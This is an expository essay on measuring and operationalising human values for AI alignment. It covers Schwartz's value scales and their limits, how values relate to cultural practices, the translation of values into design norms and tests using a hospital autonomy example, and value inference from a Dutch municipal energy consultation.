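Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, compares the survey with three versions of the portrait questionnaire:

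| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes to complete | Average reliability of the ten values | Samples that separated all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 | 30% of 49 |
| Portraits, 40 items | 40 | 4–8 | 0.64 | 44% of 97 |
| Portraits, 21 items | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 | 79% of 71 |
| Portraits, revised | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 | 80% of 90 |

Reliability here means how closely people's answers to the items for one value agree with each other, with 1 as the maximum. The shortest version's reliability of 0.57 is low, partly because Schwartz deliberately chose varied items to cover each value's whole section of the circle, and answers to varied items agree less. The European Social Survey (2023) nevertheless uses this version. In his proposal to its organisers, Schwartz argued that values are basic orientations underlying much of what social scientists want to study.

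### Centring

People also use rating scales differently. One person gives almost everything a 5, while another rarely goes above 4. Schwartz therefore subtracts each person's average rating from her individual ratings, a step called centring:

priority of a value = rating of that value − the person's mean rating over all items

Suppose Anna rates security 5.0 and her mean rating is 4.5, while Ben rates it 4.0 and his mean is 3.0. Anna's raw rating is higher, but Ben gives security higher priority, because his rating is 1.0 above his mean and Anna's is only 0.5 above hers. Instructions for the 21-item scale from GESIS, a German social science institute, recommend centring whenever researchers compare people or groups, or correlate values with anything else.

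Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. When Ben has to choose between a safe job and an exciting one, his choice depends on how important security is to him compared with his other values. Centring doesn't change the order of one person's values or the distances between them, but it makes a difference when a researcher or an AI system compares several people or combines their answers.

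Borg and Bardi doubt that the mean is always noise. Anna may care more about values in general. They found that people with high mean ratings were more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). Some of this could be the yes-saying that Schwartz wants to remove, since the question about feeling positive also asked for agreement. However, the mean also correlated 0.14 with self-rated health, and yes-saying is a less natural explanation there because people graded their health from very bad to very good instead of agreeing with a statement.

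Centring also makes values look more opposed than they do in the raw ratings. Centred scores add up to zero, so, like Rokeach's ranks, they must correlate negatively on average. In the raw data from Borg and Bardi's six samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations between values were positive, so people who rated one value highly usually rated the others highly too. Centring has a similar effect on correlations between values and personality traits. Borg and Bardi cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Parks-Leduc and colleagues in which the value of power correlated −0.57 with agreeableness with centred ratings, but only −0.25 with raw ones.

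Centring doesn't create the circle, since Borg and Bardi also found it in all six samples with raw ratings, though it was less perfectly round. Centring does affect how strong the oppositions look. A designer who uses centred scores should interpret a negative correlation between power and benevolence as a difference in priorities, not as evidence that ambitious people dislike helping their friends.

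### How well the circle holds across cultures

Researchers usually test the circle with multidimensional scaling, a method that places items that people answer similarly close together on a flat map. The map supports the theory if the items for each value fall in their own region and the regions follow the predicted order. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) used data from 97 samples in 44 countries. By 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues could examine maps of 344 samples from 83 countries.

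To test the list of 19 values, the researchers gave a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries, about two-thirds of them students. In 80% of the 15 samples, at least 17 of the 19 values formed separate regions. The order was mostly as predicted, but benevolence and universalism had swapped places in all 15 samples. The statistical model fell short of the usual standard of fit until they dropped nine of the 57 items. Choosing items after seeing the answers makes a theory look better supported than it is, so the result needed a test on new people.

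Schwartz and Cieciuch supplied one, with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. They report that the revised questionnaire perfectly reproduced the predicted order of values across the groups. However, their table lists the values in the order that the 2012 data had produced, with benevolence next to self-direction, so they appear to have corrected the prediction before testing it. This is legitimate, and the new data support the corrected circle, but the theory of the 1990s did not predict this detail. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups.

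Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found that it consistently measured all 19 values and the four groups. Coverage is thinner in Africa, which supplied only two of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups (Ghana and South Africa) and less than 2% of the respondents. Both groups answered in English. The data for the 19 values therefore can't support a claim about "every culture".

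The number of values researchers can distinguish also depends on the method of testing. On a map, researchers draw the boundaries between values themselves, and they may bend the lines. Confirmatory factor analysis is stricter because researchers specify in advance which items reflect which value, then check how well this model reproduces the correlations in the data. With the 21-item questionnaire, maps separated all ten values in 79% of samples. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that studies using factor analysis on the same questionnaire could identify only seven, and had to merge some neighbouring values. Schwartz can fairly say that his theory expects this, since neighbouring values should blur if the circle is a continuum. But anyone who builds a system on ten separate scores from this questionnaire is relying on distinctions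 that the data may not contain.

Even for those seven values, researchers could not establish scalar invariance, which roughly means that people in different countries who hold a value equally strongly give it the same rating. Without it, a higher average for security in Poland than in Portugal might reflect how people in the two countries use the scale. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect to find scalar invariance across 49 groups, but they reply that the weaker kind they found for almost all values is enough to compare what each value correlates with and how people in each country rank their values.

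Some ideas, such as health, do not fit the scheme. On the maps from the original survey, the health item lay far from security in 45% of 255 samples, and Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the meaning of health may vary a great deal between cultures. This is a concern for anyone who plans to use these scores in a hospital. Schwartz admits that nobody can test definitively whether the ten values are complete. Researchers in 18 countries added items for local values that they thought might be missing, and the analyses found no new basic value.

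### Do values predict behaviour?

People's values are related to their behaviour, but modestly and unevenly. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) ran three studies comparing people's values with common behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related.

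This is awkward for AI alignment because developers care a great deal about safety, kindness and respect for rules, which are close to the values whose stated importance is the weakest guide to what people do.

In Borg and Bardi's figures, Tradition correlated 0.27 with how often people attended religious services, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation (0.27 squared). Hedonism correlated 0.21 with how often people met friends, relatives or colleagues, and accounted for about 4%. Poor measurement partly explains why these shares are small. If a questionnaire's reliability is 0.57, a true correlation of 0.40 with a perfectly measured behaviour shows up as 0.40 × √0.57, or about 0.30. Correcting for the same reliability would raise Tradition's share for religious services to about 13%, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

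Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms are part of the reason. Most people are considerate towards colleagues because everyone around them expects it, whether or not they especially value benevolence. Few people face similar pressure to skydive, so those who skydive probably value excitement. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a system can infer little about people's values from seeing them obey a norm.

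Schwartz also argues that correlating an action with a single value is not enough, because the action depends on both the values that favour it and the values that oppose it. The teacher's decision about the headship depends on how much they value achievement relative to benevolence, so neither score alone would predict it well. Schwartz's questionnaires deliberately leave out context. People's priorities at work may differ somewhat from their priorities in general, and he points out that researchers can change the instructions to measure values in one setting. For a system with a single job, such as scheduling hospital staff, a questionnaire adapted in this way would probably be a better starting point than the general one.

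All these instruments rely on people's own reports. Schwartz's portrait format asks people how much they resemble a described person, so they don't have to describe their values in the abstract, but it doesn't correct for people who misjudge themselves or want to look good. A selfish man can sincerely decide that he resembles a person who cares about others. If respondents also report their own behaviour, the same flattering self-image will inflate the correlation between their reported values and behaviour.

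### Why alignment researchers turned to Schwartz

Dönmez and Falenska say Schwartz's theory is widely used to model value priorities and trade-offs among individuals and cultures. They class Rokeach's survey as a framework for individuals and place Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory between the individual and the universal. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, describes recurring moral concerns, such as harm and fairness, and how much weight different groups give them.

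Schwartz's work has several practical advantages. His questionnaires produce numerical scores with distances between values, while Rokeach's produce only a ranking. Schwartz's circle indicates which values are likely to conflict before a system meets a particular case, and some designers have based formal models of an agent's decisions on it. His questionnaires exist in dozens of languages, and one takes less than five minutes, so it is also easy to give to a language model. Psychologists have favoured Schwartz's values too. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found 34 articles that used them and ten that used moral foundations.

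Moral foundations theory is also narrower than Schwartz's theory. It suits a system that has to judge whether an action is wrong or understand why conservatives and liberals disagree about it, but much of what people ask of an assistant isn't a moral question. The teacher weighing up her headship is thinking about ambition, novelty and a settled life as well as her duty to her father, and Schwartz's theory covers all of these.

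A convenient measure can still be inaccurate, however, and Rokeach's distinction between ends and means remains useful. Schwartz's own survey partly preserves it by listing some items as nouns and others as adjectives, but the scores for the ten values don't reflect it. "Honest" and "helpful" both count towards benevolence. An agent given only a single benevolence score could tell a patient a comforting lie and treat the help as making up for the dishonesty.

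Rokeach's respondents rank honesty and helpfulness as separate items on one list, and ends such as family security on another. A designer could follow that division by having an agent pursue the ends and treating honesty as a limit on how it may do so. Respondents never weigh a value on one list against a value on the other, so the designer would have to ask them directly how firm the limit should be.

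## How values are separated from the practices that express them

*Aligning artificial intelligence with human values* (Han, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of duelling, which custom once required of a gentleman whose honour had been insulted. McKinlay and colleagues add that duelling is now illegal in many countries, but people still understand honour as a value and express it in other ways.

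Practices also differ between people living at the same time. The World Economic Forum's contributors point out that some people show respect by shaking hands and others by avoiding touch. In some cultures, patient autonomy usually means that doctors give patients all the information and let them decide. In others, the family commonly takes part in the decision, which the contributors describe as a collective approach to autonomy.

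A designer can go wrong here in two ways. One is to mistake a practice for the value. A reception robot that has learned that respect means holding out a hand will offend visitors who avoid touch. The other is to state the value so abstractly that it rules nothing out. "Treat visitors with respect" is compatible with offering a hand, withholding it, and almost anything else the designer prefers. A better instruction would be "let the visitor make the first move, and return the greeting they offer", which favours neither custom but forbids the robot from reaching for the visitor's hand first. If a designer can't name an action that a statement of a value forbids, the statement is too vague to guide a design.

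### What people share when practices differ

Han and colleagues argue that designers can define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the stable life tasks that AI systems will carry out. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and particularly on the theory of material values developed by the German philosophers Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann. "Material" here means that values have content, in contrast to Kant's purely formal moral law.

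Scheler thought that people grasp values through feeling, much as they perceive colours through sight, and that objects and actions carry values without being identical to them. Many different actions can therefore carry the same value. We can recognise that a duellist cared about honour even if we think he was foolish to fight for it. If Scheler is right, a designer can start with the few values that matter for a task, such as helping someone choose a treatment, and then ask which actions carry those values for the people involved, without needing a complete catalogue of human customs.

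The second part of the argument concerns technological mediation, the idea that technology shapes how people perceive the world and act in it. Glasses, for example, change what their wearer sees. Han and colleagues think that designers and users can bring a system closer to human values through mediation. If a hospital tool shows a patient three treatments side by side, it affects what she sees as her choices, and the designer can learn from her reaction what is missing.

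Schwartz's surveys are better evidence than phenomenology for the claim that people share a limited set of values, because an engineer cannot check whether two people feel the same value. The idea of a stable life task also needs care, because people may describe the same task differently. A doctor may see it as choosing a treatment, while the patient's daughter sees it as looking after her father, and the two descriptions suggest different values.

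### Asking what a practice is for

The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable that influences people's choice of means and ends. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology explains that "desirable" here covers only desires that people consider justified. This suggests that a designer can identify the value behind a practice by asking people how they justify it. The designer can ask what the practice is for, and whether people would drop it if it stopped serving that end.

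The handshake is easy to separate from the respect it expresses. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people replaced it with a nod or an elbow bump, and they didn't respect each other any less. The values behind a duel are harder to identify. A duellist might say he fought to restore his good name. If a public apology would have restored it equally well and he still wanted to fight, the duel must also have served some other end, such as proving his courage.

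Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, suggest that developers of new technologies ask similar questions about what challenge a routine responded to and what makes it fit its circumstances. They also recommend looking for the situation in which a rule works best, and then for variations that make people uneasy. For family consent, the best case might be a frightened patient with a devoted and well-informed daughter. People might be less comfortable with the practice if the daughter stands to inherit the patient's house.

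One of their examples also shows a limit of the test. Someone who drives to work every day doesn't decide each morning that comfort matters more than sustainability. She may have started because there was no bus. If she switches to a new bus route when it opens, driving was only a means of getting to work. If she keeps driving, she may value comfort, or she may not have thought about it. So we learn more about people's values when they drop a practice than when they keep it.

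People may also refuse to give up a practice because they consider it part of the value. A believer, for example, is unlikely to see prayer as a replaceable way of being devout. The designer of a hospital scheduling system should therefore protect prayer times rather than look for a substitute for prayer.

Who answers also matters. Relatives may say that family consent protects the patient from distress, while the patient finds that it keeps her from knowing what is wrong with her. A designer who asks only the people in charge of a practice will probably hear the most flattering account of its purpose.

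### The examples that come to mind

If people in different countries share values but practise them differently, they should give different examples of the same value. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. A value instantiation is a concrete example of a value. For instance, recycling is an instantiation of protecting the environment.

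In the first study, 630 people described situations in which they considered a value important, including who was there and what they did. The participants were mostly students and came from one city each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. The study covered 23 of the values in Schwartz's survey, but each participant answered for only four, which left roughly 35 people per value in each country.

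Some answers reflected local conditions. Brazilians mentioned electric fences as an example of family security and, for success, passing the competitive entrance tests that lead to secure, prestigious jobs. Indians mentioned caste in connection with equality. Saving water came up more often in the dry north-east of Brazil than in rainy Wales, but the Indian students barely mentioned it, although water is scarce where they live. Hanel and colleagues suggest that the students may have taken saving water for granted, or seen it as a necessity rather than a way to protect the environment.

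The study found fewer national differences than the researchers expected, though. Only two examples differed between countries by at least 50 percentage points. In Brazil, 62% of respondents gave putting rubbish in a bin as an example of protecting the environment, compared with 3% in India. In Britain, 57% gave art as an example of creativity, compared with 6% in India. No example differed that much between Brazil and Britain. The Indian results are also harder to compare, because students there answered in English, usually their second language, and the researchers struggled to interpret some of the replies.

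People within each country also disagreed a great deal. At least half of a country's participants agreed on an example only seven times each in Brazil and Britain, and never in India. A system that guessed a user's customs from her nationality would therefore often be wrong, so a hospital that wants to know whether a patient would like her family involved should ask her.

The second study tested whether people recognise examples of a value that they don't come up with on their own. Hanel and colleagues gave 427 Brazilian and 250 British students examples such as "saving water" and asked which of six values each one promoted, with "don't know" as another option. An example counted as correctly matched if significantly more people chose the value it came from than any other answer.

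| Source of the example | Matched by Brazilians | Matched by Britons |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly British answers | 34 of 46 | 45 of 46 |
| Mainly Brazilian answers | 37 of 57 | 37 of 56 |
| Answers from both countries | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| The researchers | 10 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

The British students did as well on the Brazilian examples as the Brazilians did. This is good evidence that people can understand a value through practices that aren't their own. The task was fairly easy, however, because the researchers had chosen the five wrong values at random. It is not hard to connect saving water with the environment when the alternatives have little to do with either.

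Britons and Brazilians sometimes linked the same behaviour to different values. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of Britons chose freedom, while 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline, which lies far from freedom on Schwartz's circle. The translation may have contributed to this difference, but a system that learned from British users that independence expresses freedom could still misread a Brazilian who thinks of it as self-control.

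Sometimes people disagree about whom a value covers. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as people in other European countries did, but supported gender equality less strongly. In Turkey, support for equality in general was even slightly negatively associated with support for gender equality. A designer can't treat this as a local custom to accommodate, like nodding instead of shaking hands, because the women who would lose from it also have a claim. Identifying the purpose of the practice won't settle what to do about it, which is a normative question.

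### Societies that want less of what they do

Hanel and colleagues studied what individuals associate with values, whereas the GLOBE Project, an international study of culture and leadership, measured values and practices separately across whole societies. More than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures rated their societies on nine dimensions, once as things are and once as they should be. For performance orientation, for example, they rated how far their society encourages and rewards improvement, and how far it should. GLOBE called the ratings of how things are "practices" and the ratings of how they should be "values".

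*Explaining the negative correlation* (Maseland and van Hoorn, 2009) recounts that the GLOBE study found a significant negative correlation between societies' values and practices on seven of its nine dimensions, and a significant positive correlation on only one. If practices express values, societies that value something more should also practise it more. GLOBE's researchers called the result "both counterintuitive and counter to conventional wisdom".

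Maseland and van Hoorn argue that the "should be" questions measure marginal preferences, meaning how much more of something people want, given what they already have. If managers in two countries care equally about predictable rules, but only one country has courts that reliably enforce contracts, managers in that country will see little need for more rules, while managers in the other will want many more. The country with fewer rules in practice will then score higher on valuing them, even though managers in both countries care about them equally. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2010), in *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data*, also point to limitations of the questionnaire.

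The marginal-preference explanation is convincing, so the correlations don't show people acting against their values. GLOBE also uses "practices" to mean managers' impressions of a whole society, which are much broader than a custom such as the handshake, and "values" to mean their wishes for society, not the principles that guide their own lives. But the result is still evidence against inferring what people want from what their society currently does. On most of GLOBE's dimensions, a system that did this would tend to recommend more of something to the societies that want it least.

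### Two ways to protect privacy

Designers can also appeal to the same value while building different practices into software. *Cultural Implications Regarding Privacy in Digital Contact Tracing Algorithms* (Haltaufderheide, Viero and Krämer, 2023) compares a German and a Japanese method of finding people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Each method's developers presented it as especially protective of privacy.

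The German Corona-Warn-App used a framework from Google and Apple. When two phones came within Bluetooth range, they exchanged temporary identifiers. Each phone stored the other's identifier, the length of the contact and how much the signal had weakened, which indicates distance. If a user later tested positive, other phones could compare their stored identifiers with a list of identifiers linked to infected people. The app then discarded encounters that were too short and estimated the risk of the rest. It used the duration and distance of encounters, but not their location.

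The Japanese method, called CIRCLE, is based on location. A doctor reports an infection to the health authorities, who collect information about the patient's movements and share it with mobile phone operators under a confidentiality agreement. When a phone owner asks whether she has been exposed, the operator compares her location records with the patient's and calculates the probability that they met. People who think privacy means keeping location data away from institutions will prefer the German design, while those who think it means that institutions use such data only for an agreed purpose could accept CIRCLE.

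Haltaufderheide and colleagues link the two designs to differences between Western and Eastern ideas of the person, time and space. They base this interpretation on technical documents and collected no data from users. CIRCLE is also hard to treat as representative of the Japanese view of privacy, because Japan's official app, COCOA, ran on the same Google and Apple framework as Germany's. The comparison is more useful as a warning about how privacy is tested. If an auditor defined privacy as "no location data leaves the phone", CIRCLE would fail before anyone had asked its users what they considered appropriate.

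### From a value to a test

Contextualisation has to produce something that a machine can use. McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers represent values through goals, norms, or measurable features of a system's surroundings. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's values hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers move down the hierarchy by making each item more specific, and move up it by asking what each item is for. The World Economic Forum's healthcare table follows the same order and adds a test at the end.

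Aler Tubella and colleagues developed a related method called the "glass box". According to the World Economic Forum, it turns moral values into explicit norms that limit a system's inputs and outputs, then monitors whether the system stays within those limits. An auditor can use it without understanding what happens inside the AI model, which is an advantage with opaque systems. But the monitoring checks only the written norms, so if they misrepresent a value, a system can comply with all of them and still violate that value.

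Patient autonomy shows how much depends on this step. In the Forum's table, the decision-support tool has to accommodate cultural preferences such as family involvement. Suppose a hospital applies this to an elderly man whose two daughters come to every appointment and do most of the talking. It might work down the hierarchy like this:

| Level | What the hospital writes | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
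| Value | Patient autonomy | Whether a patient who leaves a decision to his family is exercising autonomy or giving it up |
| Norm | Each patient decides who hears his results and who takes part in the decision | Whether he may hand over the decision completely, and how he can take it back |
| Design requirement | Before it displays any results, the tool asks the patient in private whom to include | What happens if he doesn't answer, and whether asking in private insults his family |
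| Test | Logs show that the question came first, and an interviewer later asks patients whether the recorded choice was really theirs | How many wrong records the hospital will tolerate |

Another hospital could start from the same value and write "tell every patient everything and accept only his own answer". Neither norm follows from "autonomy" by logic alone. The first suits the daughters' family better, while the second better protects a patient whose relatives bully him. The lower rows also contain judgements, though they look more technical. For example, if the patient doesn't answer, the software must include or exclude his daughters by default, and either choice favours one understanding of autonomy. If the value were fairness, designers would also have to choose between conflicting measures of it.

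Suppose the hospital tests the tool on 200 patients. In the logs, the question always comes before the results, so a glass box that monitors this norm reports no violations. But the interviewer finds that 20 of the 120 patients who chose to involve their families would have preferred to decide alone. The staff discover that relatives were holding the tablet while the patients answered. The norm was sound, but the design did not give patients the privacy it called for. The hospital can fix this by having a nurse ask the question while the family waits outside.

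Other patients complain that they never wanted the question, because being asked to choose made it look as if they distrusted their daughters. The norm assumes that an autonomous person makes an explicit choice, so better software won't solve the problem. The hospital could let a patient say "ask my daughter" once and treat that as his decision until he changes his mind. Some doctors will object that a patient under pressure would say the same thing. The hospital is then back at the top of the hierarchy, deciding what it means by autonomy, which it can't determine from its logs.

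Moving upwards can also reveal requirements that don't serve the intended value. Suppose the tool makes the patient sign every screen. If staff ask what the signatures are for, they may learn that the hospital wants to be able to prove in court that it informed him. That aim may be legitimate, but it protects the hospital, so the signatures shouldn't count as evidence of autonomy.

A hierarchy that designers write in advance can't cover every situation. McKinlay and colleagues give the example of a care robot that moves from a patient's room to a relative's, where different values may matter, and has to adjust its behaviour on the way. They discuss building definite values into the system and leaving it to work out what its stakeholders value in each situation. The second approach is more flexible but less predictable, so they consider it safer to give the system clear values and clear methods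 for applying them. For the hospital, this could mean that the tool chooses among staff-approved interpretations of autonomy and refers unfamiliar cases to a person.

### Whether values have content of their own

Every step so far assumes that there is a value to translate. Boenink and Kudina criticise this assumption as the "entity trap". Nouns such as "autonomy" and "privacy" make values sound like objects ready to be found, but people learn what autonomy means by valuing things in actual situations. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Boenink and Kudina treat the noun as shorthand for much past experience. It gives guidance only once people have worked out what it means in the case at hand. A doctor committed to autonomy still has to work out how to respect it when a patient visits with the same minor complaint for the third week in a row.

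They conclude that asking people to name their values, or copying values from official documents, is at most a first step, and that researchers should study what people do and how they came to do it. This helps when values conflict. If the meanings of autonomy and family loyalty are open to interpretation, the hospital can ask whether deciding together with one's daughters is a form of autonomy, and perhaps avoid trading some of one value for the other, which would be its only option if both were fixed quantities.

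Boenink and Kudina leave open the metaphysical question of whether values have any content apart from practices. They accept abstract values as a starting point and offer their approach as a complement to existing ones. A more radical version of this view, on which values have no such content, has trouble explaining how people criticise a practice. Someone who complains that patients sign consent forms without understanding them is saying that the form fails to serve autonomy. If autonomy meant nothing more than signing the form, the complaint would make no sense. And if the meaning of a value lay wholly in local practices, the British students should have struggled more than the Brazilians with the Brazilian examples.

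But some values lose most of their meaning when designers separate them from the practices around them. The forum post *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems* applies the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between thin and thick concepts. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "right", are abstract. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "brave" and "loyal", both describe and evaluate, and depend on the practices and history they come from. The post argues that developers mostly optimise AI systems for thin stand-ins such as "helpfulness" and "harmlessness".

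Honour is a thick concept, so a machine would have little to work with unless it had some idea of what counts as an insult, whose opinion matters and how a person can recover a lost reputation. This problem is current as well as historical. *Honor Ethics* (Husain, Wu and Demetriou, 2023) argues that the ethics of AI has grown out of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that considering honour would bring it closer to a global perspective. A designer who knows honour only from stories about duels would have to learn from people who live by it now.

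A value can be separated from any one practice that expresses it, but probably not from all of them. A hospital could abolish the consent form and still respect autonomy, but not if it also stopped informing patients, asking their permission and accepting their refusals. This is an argument for designers to record a value with varied examples and the reasons people give for them, rather than as a definition alone.

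### When translation changes the value

Even if a value has content of its own, the people who translate it may end up with something else. In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats describes how this happened to transparency. He and Sonja Trifuljesko did long-term fieldwork at a Finnish start-up that created public registers of the AI systems used by the city governments of Helsinki and Amsterdam.

The start-up began with several principles, including fairness, and settled on transparency because its staff thought it would enable the others. They then had to decide what would count as transparency, and chose a register in which developers disclosed facts about their systems, such as possible risks and how they handled privacy. The start-up consulted AI developers, city governments and members of the public to refine the list of disclosures, then built a website with different levels of detail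 for casual visitors, journalists and developers. By the end, transparency had come to mean organisations reporting information about themselves.

This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The start-up could not force companies to reveal everything, and it needed the cooperation of people who had their own interests in what transparency would involve. The meaning of the word had also already been changing beyond the start-up. Moats cites Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who argue that transparency used to mean companies opening their records and accounts to outside watchdogs, but in machine learning it has come to mean explaining how a model reaches its decisions.

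Moats accepts that some narrowing is inevitable, since no organisation can take every action that a principle might support. He suggests asking how reversible the narrowing is and how well the process responds to complaints from outsiders. He also wonders why people start with principles at all, when they could start with a problem and then decide which principles apply. The hospital, for example, could start with the complaint about relatives and tablets.

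Asking what the register is for does expose the problem. One purpose of transparency is to let outsiders hold a city to account, but a journalist who reads the register won't learn about a fault that a developer left out of its entry. To serve that purpose, the city would also have to let someone independent inspect the systems and check the entries. But asking what the register is for only helps while somebody remembers the purpose. Once officials take transparency to mean a complete register, they can check every level of the hierarchy and find nothing wrong.

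Moats's account comes from a single start-up, so we can't infer from it how often values narrow in this way. It does suggest an easy precaution: writing down the interpretations available at each step and the reasons for rejecting them. The hospital would then have a record that it considered telling every patient everything in private, and decided against it out of respect for families like the one with the two daughters. If a patient later complains that her relatives kept her diagnosis from her, the staff will know which decision to reconsider.

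## How people's values are found out and combined

After a hospital decides what autonomy requires of its software, it still has to find out how much its patients care about autonomy compared with safety, and decide what to do when patients disagree. Researchers call this value inference. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps.

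| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What people do in a setting, and the reasons they give for it | A list of the values relevant to that setting |
| Estimation | The same record, plus the list | Each person's ranking of the values |
| Aggregation | Everyone's rankings | A ranking for the group, or several |

Psychologists' questionnaires start with a ready-made list of values and go straight to estimation. Liscio and colleagues prefer to start from behaviour in the setting itself, because people's answers to general questions are often hypothetical and may not match what they do. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may put safety first during a pandemic.

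A Dutch consultation shows how the first two steps work. In April and May 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked 1,376 residents what mattered to them in its future energy policy. Each resident divided 100 points among six options, which included having the municipality take the lead, having residents do it themselves, and concentrating large-scale generation in a few places. Residents could also write a reason for each option they gave points to. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) used the answers to estimate how each person ranked the values involved. A later version of the study, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), reports that 876 people wrote a total of 3,229 reasons.

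### Choosing the list

Four annotators read the reasons, marked the words that pointed to values, and agreed on a list of 18 values. Some, such as self-determination, resemble Schwartz's values. Others are specific to the setting, such as leadership, which here means that somebody should take charge of the energy system.

To keep the analysis manageable, Siebert and colleagues used only values that the annotators had marked at least 250 times. They also excluded necessity, which had 431 annotations, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value, as Liscio, Siebert and colleagues explain in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation*. This left cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. A cut-off is reasonable for testing a method, but it would matter a great deal if the municipality based its policy on the result. Equality had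 113 annotations and a fair distribution of benefits and burdens had 185, so both dropped out. If the annotators had treated them as a single value, fairness, it would have had 298 annotations and stayed in.

Liscio (2022) reports that a more systematic method called Axies, in which language software guides annotators through a body of opinions, produced lists of values that did not depend on who applied it. This makes the process less arbitrary, but somebody must still decide how many mentions a value needs before it counts. A value that matters enormously to a few residents will also score low on any count of mentions.

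### Why choices alone are not enough

Suppose a resident gives 40 points to the option in which residents do it themselves. She may value self-determination, distrust the municipality, or have a roof that suits solar panels, and her points are consistent with all three explanations.

More choices would help, but they would not solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that AI researchers commonly model people as "noisily rational". In this model, the probability that a person chooses option *c* is proportional to

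exp(*β* × *U*(*c*))

where *U*(*c*) is how much she wants the option and *β* is how reliably she picks what she wants. If *β* is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows she almost always picks her favourite.

Her choices reveal only the product of *U* and *β*. A resident who cares a lot but answers carelessly (*U* = 10, *β* = 0.1) behaves exactly like one who cares little but answers carefully (*U* = 1, *β* = 1). Reversing both signs also leaves the product unchanged, so the same choices fit equally well with a resident who hates whatever she picks and is reliably wrong about how to get what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out this possibility.

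We dismiss the perverse resident because we assume that people mostly act sensibly, and an AI system also needs to start with an assumption of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it assume people make good use of their limited time and attention. It would treat a choice that someone thought about for a week as better evidence of their values than one they made in a hurry.

### What the residents' reasons added

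Siebert and colleagues tried several ways of estimating each resident's ranking of values. To estimate it from choices alone, they first made a table of the values relevant to each option, counting a value as relevant if at least 20 of the reasons for that option mentioned it. A value's score was the total points the resident had given to the options it was relevant to. For example, if a resident divided her points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20, leadership would score 60 because it was relevant to the first three options. Self-determination was relevant to the first, second and fifth, so it would score 30. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six, so it scores 100 and comes top however a resident divides her points.

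When they used reasons alone, the researchers counted how often a resident mentioned each value. They also combined residents' reasons with their points, giving priority to the reasons when the two conflicted. For example, if a resident supported energy storage because she valued cooperation and didn't mention cost, the method could stop counting her storage points towards cost-effectiveness. The researchers took this rule from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when you deliberate.

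Two evaluators who knew the consultation, but not the methods, then read residents' choices and reasons. For pairs of values, they judged which mattered more to the resident or whether the two mattered equally. Both evaluators gave a verdict on 269 of the same comparisons and agreed on only 122 of them, or 45%. The later version of the study reports how often each method matched them on those 122:

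| Method | Matched the evaluators |
|---|---|
| Choices alone | 27% |
| Reasons alone | 68.9% |
| Choices and reasons combined | 71.3% |

The researchers emphasise that the combined method did 2.64 times as well as choices alone (3.31 times in the 2022 version). Reasons alone are a more informative baseline. Adding choices to them raised the score by 2.4 percentage points, which is three comparisons out of 122 and could easily be luck.

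These results don't show that choices are poor evidence of people's values. The choices-only method matched the evaluators less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking at random among the three possible verdicts. It put cost-effectiveness first for everyone, which makes it a weak baseline, and a method using a table of how strongly each option served each value might do much better. The researchers also drew the comparisons from cases where their methods disagreed, so the scores don't describe typical cases. The evaluators had read the residents' reasons, which favours methods that use them, and nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right.

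Still, the method affected what residents appeared to want. On average, leadership ranked last when the researchers used only residents' choices and first when they used only their reasons. A council that received only one of these rankings would not know how much it depended on the method.

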